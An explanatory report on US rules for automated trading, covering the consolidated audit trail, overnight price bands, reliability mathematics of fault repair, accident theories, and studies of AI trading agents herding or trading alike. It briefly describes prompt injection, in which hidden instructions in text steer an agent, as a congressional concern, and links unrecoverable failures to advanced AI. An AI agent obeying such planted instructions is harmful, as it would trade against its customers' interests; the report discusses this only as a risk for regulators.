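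Cost has been the main complaint about the consolidated audit trail. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA approved a first 2025 budget of $248 million, more than four times that estimate, and then a 2026 budget of $156 million. Much of the increase came from growth in trading. The original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. By a rough measure, dividing the first 2025 budget by the 2024 record count, the cost per million records was about $1.60, down from $3.80 in the 2016 estimate.

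Brokers and exchanges also disputed who should pay for the audit trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of sharing the costs, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged that method in court within days of its approval in March 2026. Another lawsuit challenges the SEC's power to require the audit trail at all.

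The SEC has cut back the audit trail in several steps. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting investors' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it exempted the names, addresses and birth years of American investors, and in January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data already stored. It has also dropped a requirement to link each order with the market prices at the time. *A Leaner CAT For 2026* (Brady, 2026) reports that the exchanges' joint company proposed further savings of $55 million to $73 million a year at the end of 2025.

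Removing customer names from the Consolidated Audit Trail probably does little harm to the study of a crash, since the sequence of orders and the customer codes remain. It hinders an inquiry into one suspect more, because regulators must now ask brokers who is behind a code. Critics thought keeping the names was dangerous. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group that led the opposition, called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

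On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and take over the consolidated audit trail (CAT). Firms would keep reporting nearly the same data, but Congress would fund the system from the federal budget. FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had supported public funding, according to Legis1. SIFMA, the lobby group for large securities firms, had also supported it. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blamed the exchanges' management for insular decisions and overspending. Comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027.

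The change would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers over who pays for the trail. It would also make the trail depend on Congress's willingness to fund it, even in years when there has been no recent crash and the need for it is less obvious.

### Do crises produce good rules?

Legal scholars have argued for years about whether rules written after a crisis are worth having. Most have in mind large Acts of Congress, such as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis.

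John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, defends crisis legislation in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that financial firms win in normal times because they are few, well organised and have a great deal at stake, while investors are numerous and each has little at stake. A crash makes voters angry enough to overcome that advantage, but reformers have to act before the anger fades. Afterwards the firms contest the details through lobbying, lawsuits and pressure on the agencies' budgets, and enforcement weakens until the next crash. Coffee calls this cycle the regulatory sine curve.

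Roberta Romano of Yale agrees that financial laws follow crises but thinks the timing makes them bad. *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) argues that legislators act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they adopt proposals that were already in circulation and may have little to do with the problem. The mistakes then last because correcting them takes a second law, which is very hard to pass in the American system. Romano would have crisis laws expire after some years unless Congress reviews and renews them, and would give agencies more freedom to experiment and grant exemptions.

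Coffee objects that an expiry date gives the industry another chance to kill a reform once the public has stopped watching. He and Romano disagree mainly over whether a review at that stage would correct errors, as Romano expects, or serve the firms that bear the rule's costs, as Coffee expects.

LULD comes close to what Romano recommends. It began as a pilot that would lapse unless the SEC extended it. The exchanges amended it repeatedly before it became permanent, and the review drew on several years of data. The industry did not use the review to get rid of LULD, an outcome Coffee might have feared. But LULD was an easy case, because dealers and exchanges benefit from a rule that spares them disputes over absurd trades.

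The audit trail supports both scholars. The SEC proposed it 20 days after the crash, when its staff had published only preliminary findings, which fits Romano's account of haste. But the SEC then spent more than six years on the details before it approved the exchanges' plan, and still badly underestimated how much data the trail would have to hold. The lawsuits and cuts look more like Coffee's sine curve, because the industry pays for the trail while the benefit goes to regulators and to investors who have mostly never heard of it. Coffee's account also fits the SEC's withdrawal in 2025 of its plan to extend Regulation SCI to large brokers, since no recent disaster at a broker had created demand for the extension.

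*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares responses to financial crises, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, Europe and Japan, and finds no standard response. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress required double hulls by law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the government mainly reorganised the agency that supervised offshore drilling. The Fukushima accident of 2011 led Germany to speed up its exit from nuclear power, while the United States kept its reactors running with extra safety equipment.

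These comparisons weaken any claim that a crisis alone determines how good the rule will be. The editors put more weight on how well governments investigate accidents and revise their rules as they learn more. On that view, the SEC should judge the audit trail by whether it makes the next investigation shorter and more accurate, which no large crash has yet tested.

Coffee and Romano also describe a harder lawmaking process than the one behind most of the rules in the table. The exchanges can amend a joint plan with the SEC's approval, without a vote in Congress. This makes errors easier to repair and makes it possible to write a rule before anything goes wrong.

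### Price bands before the first overnight session

In 2026 several American exchanges were preparing to trade shares overnight. LULD's ordinary bands apply only in the daytime session, so on 27 May the exchanges and FINRA filed Amendment 27 to the LULD plan to add price limits from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC received no comments and approved it on 5 August, ten weeks after the filing. The original plan had taken almost 14 months from filing to approval.

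In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock's bands depend on two reference prices: its official closing price that afternoon and the price of the last trade of normal size before 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher.

Suppose a stock closes at $50, announces poor results and is trading at $42 by 7:45 p.m. Its bands for the night are $33.60 and $60. If the exchanges used only the closing price, the lower band would be $40. That is just $2 below the 7:45 price, so the band could block trades that reflected real news.

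Unlike the daytime bands, these stay in place all night, so they limit how far a stock can fall before 4 a.m.

Low-priced stocks get much less protection. For a stock that closed at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from the reference price, so that the permitted range never shrinks to a few cents. Because 20% of any price below $15 is less than $3, the limits on those stocks are wider than 20%. A stock at $6 can trade between $3 and $9. For a stock at $3 or less, the lower band is at or below zero and gives no protection against a fall. Leveraged funds also have wider limits. A fund that aims for three times the daily return of an index has bands of 60%.

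When a price reaches a band overnight, exchanges reject orders outside the band but do not automatically pause trading. A stock's main exchange may choose to halt trading, for example if orders keep arriving beyond the limits, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night. According to the SEC, the exchanges said in their filing that they expected too few traders to be active for a reopening auction to work. Leaving out automatic pauses avoids the repeated halts that hurt funds in August 2015, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever is on duty. The sterling crash of 2016 showed how much that judgement can matter at night.

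The exchanges expect the bands to have little effect on most nights. They tested this on data from Blue Ocean, a private venue that already traded overnight, and found that the limits would affect about one security a day and less than 0.1% of trading volume. Blue Ocean rejected orders more than 20% from a recent price, so the exchanges could not tell from its trades what would have happened without a limit. They used bands of 18% as a substitute, reasoning that if many orders went past 20%, others would cluster just short of it.

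They describe these rules as a first phase. In the second phase, planned for the last quarter of 2027, the bands would probably move with prices, as they do in the daytime. They might also be narrower and differ between large and small companies. The processors of the consolidated data feed would calculate them. For now each stock's main exchange does so, because the processors were busy with other software changes.

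The overnight sessions opened on time, at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026). The bands were due to start the same night. They probably did, but this is unconfirmed because press accounts of the opening do not mention them.

The new overnight sessions accept only limit orders (Randall, 2026, *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*), which excludes the kind of market order that sold shares for a penny in 2010. Traders still need some protection, because the gap between buying and selling prices for S&P 500 companies is about three times as wide at night as in the daytime. Overnight trading made up only about 0.8% of the value of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026, before the exchanges joined in.

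The exchanges could write this rule early because they already knew the failure mode. In their filing, they cite the 2010 crash and warn that thin trading at night could make a similar one more likely. They also had a working model to copy, since the private venues had adopted 20% limits on their own. And they had time to prepare, because they could not open at night until the consolidated data feed was also running at night. The SEC's *Consolidated Tape Association; Order Approving the Fortieth Substantive Amendment* (2026) shows that the feed's operators had been planning its longer hours since at least January.

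Amendment 27 is therefore good evidence that regulators and exchanges can apply a lesson from one setting to another before anyone is harmed, but much weaker evidence that they could foresee a new kind of failure. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, has pointed out that short sellers will not have to find shares to borrow before they sell at night, a possible source of trouble that price bands were not designed for.

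## Whether repairing one fault at a time makes a system safe

Most American rules on automated trading repaired a weakness that a failure had exposed. Engineers, political scientists and physicists have argued for decades about how safe a system can become this way, mostly in relation to software, aircraft and nuclear reactors. The answer depends on how many faults the system contains, how often each one causes a failure, how quickly people add new ones, and how likely the system is to survive a failure.

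### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning from failures in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they have shown that it is safe. He used the term anticipation for trying to predict and prevent dangers, and described it as "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*). He usually preferred resilience, the ability to recover from a failure and learn from it.

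A regulator who guards against every imaginable danger spends most of the money on ones that never occur, and still misses some that do. General resources such as cash, knowledge and spare capacity help whatever happens. The Federal Reserve's ability to supply cash in October 1987 was one such resource, because it worked without anyone knowing why shares had fallen. *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary of Wildavsky's ideas from the free-market advocacy group CEI, adds that wealth itself protects people, so an expensive safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents.

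Wildavsky also argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people have less experience of it. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant refuted his earlier article claiming that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". But he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, so part of his disagreement with his critics is about which failures are small enough to learn from.

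Commercial aviation is the best evidence for his view. Investigators study each serious crash, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators then change aircraft, training and procedures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight of them, or one for every 4.8 million flights, were fatal, killing 394 people on board.

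The overall airline accident rate has stopped falling, at least for now. IATA puts it at 1.32 per million flights in 2025, compared with an average of 1.31 over the ten years to 2025. Fatal accidents are so rare that their number varies widely, from one in 2023 to seven in 2024. Two crashes caused more than 77% of the deaths on board in 2025, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. Ten years of data therefore cannot show whether flying is still getting less deadly.

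Aviation also relies heavily on anticipation. Designers duplicate critical parts, regulators test new models before they carry passengers, and pilots report near misses. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The long fall in deaths is therefore evidence for repair combined with prevention, and there is no aviation industry that used only one of them for comparison.

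Boeing's 737 MAX is the hard case for repairing one fault at a time. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and a control program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Within ten days the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond, and Boeing began rewriting the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left uncorrected. Airlines kept flying the aircraft, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same program malfunctioned, killing 157 people.

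Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA let it return in November 2020 with software that compares two sensors. The repair appears to have worked, but it came only after the second crash. Grounding is a cause-independent limit because it protects passengers before anyone has finished diagnosing the fault, and a grounding after the Lion Air crash would have prevented the second one. The repair also could not help with other faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had left out its bolts, though nobody died.

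### How quickly repair lowers the failure rate

Software engineers have worked out how much repair can achieve if it goes perfectly. Suppose a system starts with N faults. Each fault strikes at random, on average r times a year, and engineers remove it for good after its first failure. The chance that a fault has not yet struck after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Only a fault that has not yet struck can cause a failure, so each one contributes r × e^(−rt) to the expected number of failures per year:

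**Expected failure rate after t years = the sum, over all N faults, of r × e^(−rt)**

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) proved in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* that this sum never exceeds N/(e × t). *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), their later paper, restates the proof. After t years, a fault that strikes often contributes little because engineers have almost certainly removed it, and a fault that hardly ever strikes also contributes little. The contribution, r × e^(−rt), is largest in between, at r = 1/t, where its slope with respect to r, (1 − rt) × e^(−rt), is zero. After ten years, the worst fault is therefore one that strikes once in ten years, and it contributes 1/(e × 10), or about 0.037 failures a year. N faults can contribute at most N times as much.

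Calculating the bound requires an estimate of the number of faults, but not of how often each one causes a failure. For example, a system might have 10 common faults that each cause a failure once a year and 90 rare ones that each cause a failure once a century.

| Years of repair | Failures a year from common faults | Failures a year from rare faults | Total | Upper bound, N/(e × t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
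| 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 10.9 | None |
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.89 | 4.57 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3.68 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.84 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The first ten years of repair cut the failure rate by more than 90%, but the next ten cut it by only about a tenth of what was left. By year ten, engineers have probably removed all the common faults but only eight or nine of the rare ones. Every later failure comes from a new fault, because engineers have repaired all the faults they have seen. The system fails about eight more times in the second decade, and each repair lowers the rate by only 0.01 failures a year. Halving the remaining failure rate would take about 69 years.

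A sharp drop in failures after a round of repairs is real progress, but it is little evidence that the rare faults are gone, because the same drop would occur if almost all of them remained.

Data from real software show the same slowdown. Littlewood and Strigini analysed tests of a command and control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the program's total running time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

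In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on faults in the company's large software products. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running time. Littlewood's *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (2005) puts the share of such faults above 60%, perhaps because it includes the next-rarest group. Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* reports that fewer than 3% of errors caused nearly two-thirds of failures. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing repairs in advance came from removing a few common faults early in a product's life.

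Faults can differ this much because programs branch. If a piece of code runs only when ten separate conditions hold, its chance of running is a product of ten probabilities, and such products vary enormously. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, found roughly the expected spread in a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. For large software with this spread, they derived a bound two or three times lower than N/(e × t).

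A system with many faults can therefore still be reliable. Littlewood estimated that Windows XP contained more than a million faults, yet Windows ran about ten times longer between failures than it had in the 1990s. With a million faults, the bound N/(e × t) would be far too high to be useful. Nobody can count the faults in a stock market, so the formula helps explain how repair works there but cannot predict the next failure.

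Repair also depends on how often a system has a chance to fail. Airlines make 38.7 million flights a year, so a fault that causes an accident once in ten million flights would lead to about four a year if every aircraft had it. The US stock market is open for only about 250 days a year. Limit up-limit down (LULD) pauses trading in single stocks thousands of times a year, so the exchanges have many chances to find and correct its faults. The market-wide circuit breaker has halted trading on only five days since 1988, so a rare fault in it could go unnoticed for generations.

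Ten years without a failure justify only moderate confidence in the next ten. Littlewood gives the rule of thumb that a system which has run for some period without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. The rule assumes that the observer knows nothing else about the failure rate. If the system is known to start with exactly one fault, Bishop and Bloomfield's method gives at least a 75% chance.

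### When repairs go wrong

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes to four large operating systems and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of those sampled were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several processes running at once, the share was 39%. Many programs in markets react to one another within milliseconds, so they may be similarly hard to fix correctly.

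An incorrect fix can leave the old fault in place or create a new one. If one repair in five adds a fault, clearing 100 original faults eventually takes 125 repairs, because repairs to the added faults add a few more. If each repair adds one fault on average, the system never improves. Linger writes that software products often reached this state, and that the worst errors usually came from fixes to other errors. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes sequences in which fixing one bug introduces another, whose repair can introduce a third.

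A bad repair can also do more harm than the fault it was meant to fix. Littlewood and Strigini call the possible increase in unreliability "unbounded", and argue that only long, trouble-free use can justify confidence in a repair. Market safeguards have also caused failures, as when LULD's pauses slowed the recovery of funds in August 2015. This supports the SEC's decision to start LULD as a pilot.

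Yin and colleagues found that developers who had never worked on the affected files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. By analogy, exchanges should help write the rules for their own systems because they know those systems best, even though they have an interest in keeping the rules cheap to follow.

### When a system's use changes

The formula also assumes that each fault causes failures at a constant rate, but the rate depends on how people use the system. When Bishop and Bloomfield ran the space agency's program with two different mixes of input, some parts of the code ran ten times as often with one mix as with the other.

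In the example with 100 faults, suppose that after ten years of repair people begin to use the system differently, and every remaining rare fault occurs ten times as often. The failure rate rises from 0.81 a year to about 8.1, which undoes nearly three-quarters of the improvement. This is an extreme case, since a new use would make some faults rarer, but it shows how a good record can lose its value even if no one adds a new mistake to the code.

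The fault in Knight Capital's old Power Peg code caused no failures until Knight reused the setting that switched the code on. Overnight trading also puts old systems to a new use, so daytime experience may not reliably show how often their faults will cause failures at night.

### When people miss a failure or misread it

Engineers cannot repair a fault if they miss the failure it causes or blame that failure on something else. Bishop and Bloomfield account for this with d, the number of failures a fault causes before engineers repair it correctly. The upper bound then rises from N/(e × t) to N × d/(e × t). If each fault in the example must cause three failures before it is repaired, the expected rate after ten years is about 1.2 failures a year instead of 0.81. Most of the increase comes from common faults that engineers would otherwise have removed.

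For the fault in the 737 MAX, d was two. Better investigations and faster action on them both lower d. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says the trade association is worried that late accident reports are holding back improvements. In markets, the consolidated audit trail is also meant to lower d.

When the cause of a failure is disputed, as with the 2010 crash, the first repair may address the wrong cause, which can raise d for cause-specific fixes. Price bands avoid this difficulty.

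### When new faults keep arriving

The number of faults, *N*, changes as exchanges add products, brokers install software and traders adopt new strategies. Suppose these changes add an average of *a* faults a year, and engineers still repair each fault perfectly after it first causes a failure. In the long run, the system fails an average of *a* times a year.

Changes to a system introduce faults, and each fault is removed only after it causes a failure. If faults are introduced faster than they are removed, hidden faults accumulate until they cause failures as often as new faults arrive. If a is the number of new faults per year, and each of n hidden faults causes failures at a rate of r per year, the system settles where r × n = a. How rarely each fault causes a failure affects how many accumulate, but not the final failure rate.

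If people add two faults a year, each causing a failure once a year on average, and repair each fault after its first failure, about two faults are present at any time and the system fails twice a year. If each fault instead causes a failure once a century on average, about 200 faults eventually accumulate and the system again fails twice a year. That accumulation takes centuries, and after ten years the added faults cause only about 0.19 failures a year. A fast-changing system can therefore look safe for decades while rare faults accumulate.

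Imperfect repair raises the long-run failure rate. If each fault causes d failures before engineers remove it, and each repair adds p new faults on average, the rate is a × d/(1 − p), where a is the number of new faults a year from other sources. With two such faults a year, two failures before each repair, and one repair in five adding a fault, the system fails five times a year. With perfect repair, which removes each fault after one failure and adds none, it would still fail twice a year.

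To get below that rate, people must add fewer faults or find them before they cause failures. Linger describes the Cleanroom method, in which programmers check their code by logical argument before running it. Teams using it averaged 3.3 errors per thousand lines over all testing, against 30 to 50 in ordinary software when testing began. Linger worked at the IBM centre that promoted the method, and the projects were not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large. Regulation SCI's testing requirements for exchanges are likewise meant to reduce the number of new faults.

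Some faults will get through despite repairs, and a firm can reduce the loss from those only by limiting the damage. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost a firm $1 million each, and the remaining one costs $460 million, roughly what Knight lost. The average cost is $5.6 million per failure. An automatic limit that stops every loss at $20 million cuts the average to $1.2 million, even though the firm fails just as often. A capital limit on a broker's orders can therefore be worth more than a long list of software repairs.

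### When a system may not survive the failure

Repairing a fault after it causes a failure can prevent only later failures from that fault. It cannot protect a system that the first failure destroys.

Suppose that each fault has a 1% chance of causing unrecoverable damage the first time it occurs. The chance that a system survives the first occurrence of fifty such faults is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Repairing each fault perfectly after it first occurs does not change this figure. For a 90% chance of surviving all fifty, the risk per fault would have to be about 0.2%. The same reasoning underlies the argument that some failures of advanced AI would allow no second try.

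The record cannot show how large this risk is for US markets. They have survived about five large episodes since 1987: the crash of that October, the 2010 crash, Knight's failure, and the turmoil of August 2015 and March 2020. If each had carried a 10% chance of ruining the wider system, markets would still have had a 59% chance of surviving all five, so their survival is almost no evidence that the risk was well below 10%. How close each episode came to disaster is better evidence. Knight's loss came nowhere near threatening the whole system, but the Brady task force believed that much worse could have followed in 1987 without the Federal Reserve.

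Trial and error works well for failures that cost one firm its capital or a few investors their savings. A failure that might disable the payment system needs to be bounded beforehand, even if nobody can say what would cause it. This is the strongest limit on Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, and he conceded the main point by allowing that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

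### Perrow and tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however carefully people run them. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that operators do not expect and may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly forces the next, so operators have little slack in which to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because he thought they were inevitable, even if they are rare.

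The bound of N/(e × t) treats faults as separate, so it works less well for accidents caused by combinations of faults. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Even if only a few of these combinations are dangerous, investigators who repair the one behind the latest accident learn little about the others. Perrow added that safety devices can make matters worse, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

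The trouble on 24 August 2015 fits this description, since market makers said that several sensible safeguards had together kept buyers away.

Perrow's critics point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks, and credited their good records to constant training, backup staff and a habit of reporting small errors. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's more convincing. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a system can have very few accidents and still be bound to have one eventually.

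A more basic complaint is that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. Without one, people can easily call a system tightly coupled after it has failed. Lodge (2009) draws the more modest lesson that different technologies need different kinds of organisation to cope with their accidents.

Trading halts address part of Perrow's argument because they loosen the coupling between parts of the market. The five-second pause in E-mini futures in 2010 and the 15-second limit state under Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) both give traders time to respond. But a halt in one market can leave traders in another without the prices they rely on, as happened with sterling in 2016. Whether a halt helps therefore depends on how much of the connected market it covers.

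### Systems tuned to known shocks

Perrow's argument concerns accidents that arise however people design a system. Carlson and Doyle (2000), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argue that good design can itself produce fragility. They describe systems that engineers or evolution have tuned to perform well under expected disturbances, but that are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected shocks. They found this pattern after adding only small amounts of design to percolation, a mathematical model of how something such as fire spreads across a grid.

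An example shows the trade-off. A forester has 1,000 acres of trees and can afford ten firebreaks, which divide the forest into eleven plots. A fire burns one whole plot and stops at the breaks. 99% of past fires started in the northern half.

| Layout | Average loss per fire, old pattern | Average loss per fire if fires start evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Ten plots of 50 acres in the north, one of 500 in the south | 55 acres | 275 acres |
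| Eleven equal plots | 91 acres | 91 acres |
| Seven plots of about 71 acres in the north, four of 125 in the south | 72 acres | 98 acres |

The first layout is the best response to past fires, but by far the worst if the pattern changes. A forester who adds a break near the starting point after each fire will end up with something like it, and will have an excellent record until a fire starts in the south.

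The comparison with market rules is limited, though, because the forester has to take protection away from the south to strengthen the north, whereas the ban on stub quotes weakened no other safeguard. A fix for one cause creates this trade-off only if it diverts money or attention from other risks, or if traders take more risk because they trust it. Carlson and Doyle's theory explains how fragility can arise, but a regulator would still need evidence that a particular rule has caused it.

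In 2002 the physicists Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer extended the model to a designer who is especially averse to large losses, and found that disastrous events became much rarer. The third layout in the table follows that approach and limits any fire to 125 acres. With this layout, the average fire burns 17 more acres if fires start in the old pattern, but 177 fewer if they are equally likely to start anywhere.

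Trading limits that apply whatever the cause of a failure have a similar benefit and drawback, but they also add new machinery that can itself fail. The false price bands of June 2024, for example, came from machinery meant to prevent false prices. Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that complexity arises mainly to make systems robust but can also make them fragile.

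A cap on damage is also designed for a particular kind of failure. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) stops sudden plunges like those of 2010 but can let through a slower fall of the same size.

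## Which failures of AI trading agents the present rules would catch

Regulators wrote the American rules on automated trading for programs that follow instructions people gave them in advance, whereas AI trading agents choose their own trades. Brokers began offering these agents to ordinary investors in 2026, and no large failure appears to have tested the rules against them yet. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, simulations and a close look at what each rule checks.

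### Agents in use in 2026

Robinhood, a broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to AI agents on 27 May 2026. A customer connects an agent from another company, and the agent trades from a separate account that holds only the money the customer puts there. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade and provides a button that disconnects the agent (Robinhood, 2026). The service began with shares only. Options followed shortly afterwards, and in July the company confirmed that crypto was next, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, an article on the comparison site Finder.

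Customers bear all the risk of their agents' orders. Robinhood writes in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and warns that they may be hard to stop in real time.

Another broker, Public, had begun rolling out its own agents on 31 March, and requires customers to approve an agent before it goes live. SoFi launched Composer in late June. Composer trades by rules that the customer sets and can test on past prices, so it is closer to an older trading program than to an agent that devises its own strategy. Coinbase introduced a crypto tool in June with strict, user-set limits on trade size and spending.

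Professional firms have been more cautious. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank conference in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that this could change quickly. Semafor reports that institutional investors, which have long used automated systems, have recently put money into agents too.

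Nobody knows precisely how much money agents control. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March survey in which 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but asking a chatbot about a stock is very different from letting it trade. The investment writer Joachim Klement wrote in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (2026) that AI-driven investing did not yet account for a major part of market activity in November.

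### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins with 13 questions about these services (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked who is responsible when a broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects the two. They also asked whether the broker's usual duties still apply, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

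Three questions bear directly on crashes. The fifth is whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as trade approval and limits on funding, positions and order size. The eleventh is whether it has studied herding, in which many traders take the same side because they follow one another or react alike to a signal. The twelfth is about agents acting on false information, including through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

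The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The SEC had published none by 13 August, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026). No public reply seems to have appeared since. This may mean little, because agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or not at all.

In a speech in May, the SEC's Atkins said that regulated firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. That principle covers a broker that builds its own agent, but it is much less clear who "deploys" an agent that a Robinhood customer brings from another company. In October the SEC said it would examine financial firms' use of AI, but the aim was protection against cyberattacks, according to Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks*.

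### Do agents follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI agents copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 London finance professionals with four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

Each trader could buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, at a price that started at 50. Traders acted one at a time and could see earlier trades. Each received a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time. In the first version of the game, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so the best strategy was always to follow the private signal. The models did this in 61% of their decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the price moved too slowly, so copying a run of earlier traders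 was sometimes profitable. The models still followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

The models did not copy others, partly because they reasoned badly. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from the signal alone and ignored what earlier trades revealed. One agent received a bad signal when the price had fallen to 15.52. It reasoned that the signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and bought. Given both the signal and the earlier trades, the asset was worth only about 7.

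Hansen and Lee then told the models when copying would be profitable. With this guidance, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions in the second version of the game, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A financial firm would probably tune its agents for profit similarly, so the low rate of herding in the basic experiment may not hold in practice.

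The models could also misread a signal that broke with convention. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, one Claude model made the wrong trade every time. The newer Claude model made no such errors, which suggests that this weakness may fade as models improve.

In another experiment, language models behaved more like people. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) describes markets with positive feedback, where expecting a higher price helps raise the price. Both people and models followed trends in these markets. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produced large price swings, as human groups did, but with GPT-4 prices settled quickly if its memory covered at least three earlier rounds.

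### Do better models behave more alike?

Agents can also take the same side of a trade without copying anyone if they react alike to the same news. Hansen and Lee's experiment could not show this because each trader had a separate private signal.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how similarly language models trade by giving seven of them the same 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the stock's recent trend and volatility, and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remainder matched between each pair of models. More capable pairs matched more closely. Having the same developer made no significant difference, so spreading customers across several AI companies may not make their trades much more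 varied.

The mathematics shows why this matters for a large crowd of agents. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remaining trades, ρ the average correlation between agents and N the number of agents. The variance of their average trade is:

**(1 − ρ) × σ²/N + ρ × σ²**

As N grows, the first term shrinks because independent quirks cancel out, but the second term stays the same. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Ten agents would therefore have a variance of about 0.011, and a million agents would still have 0.010. If their quirks were independent, ten agents would have a variance of only 0.002.

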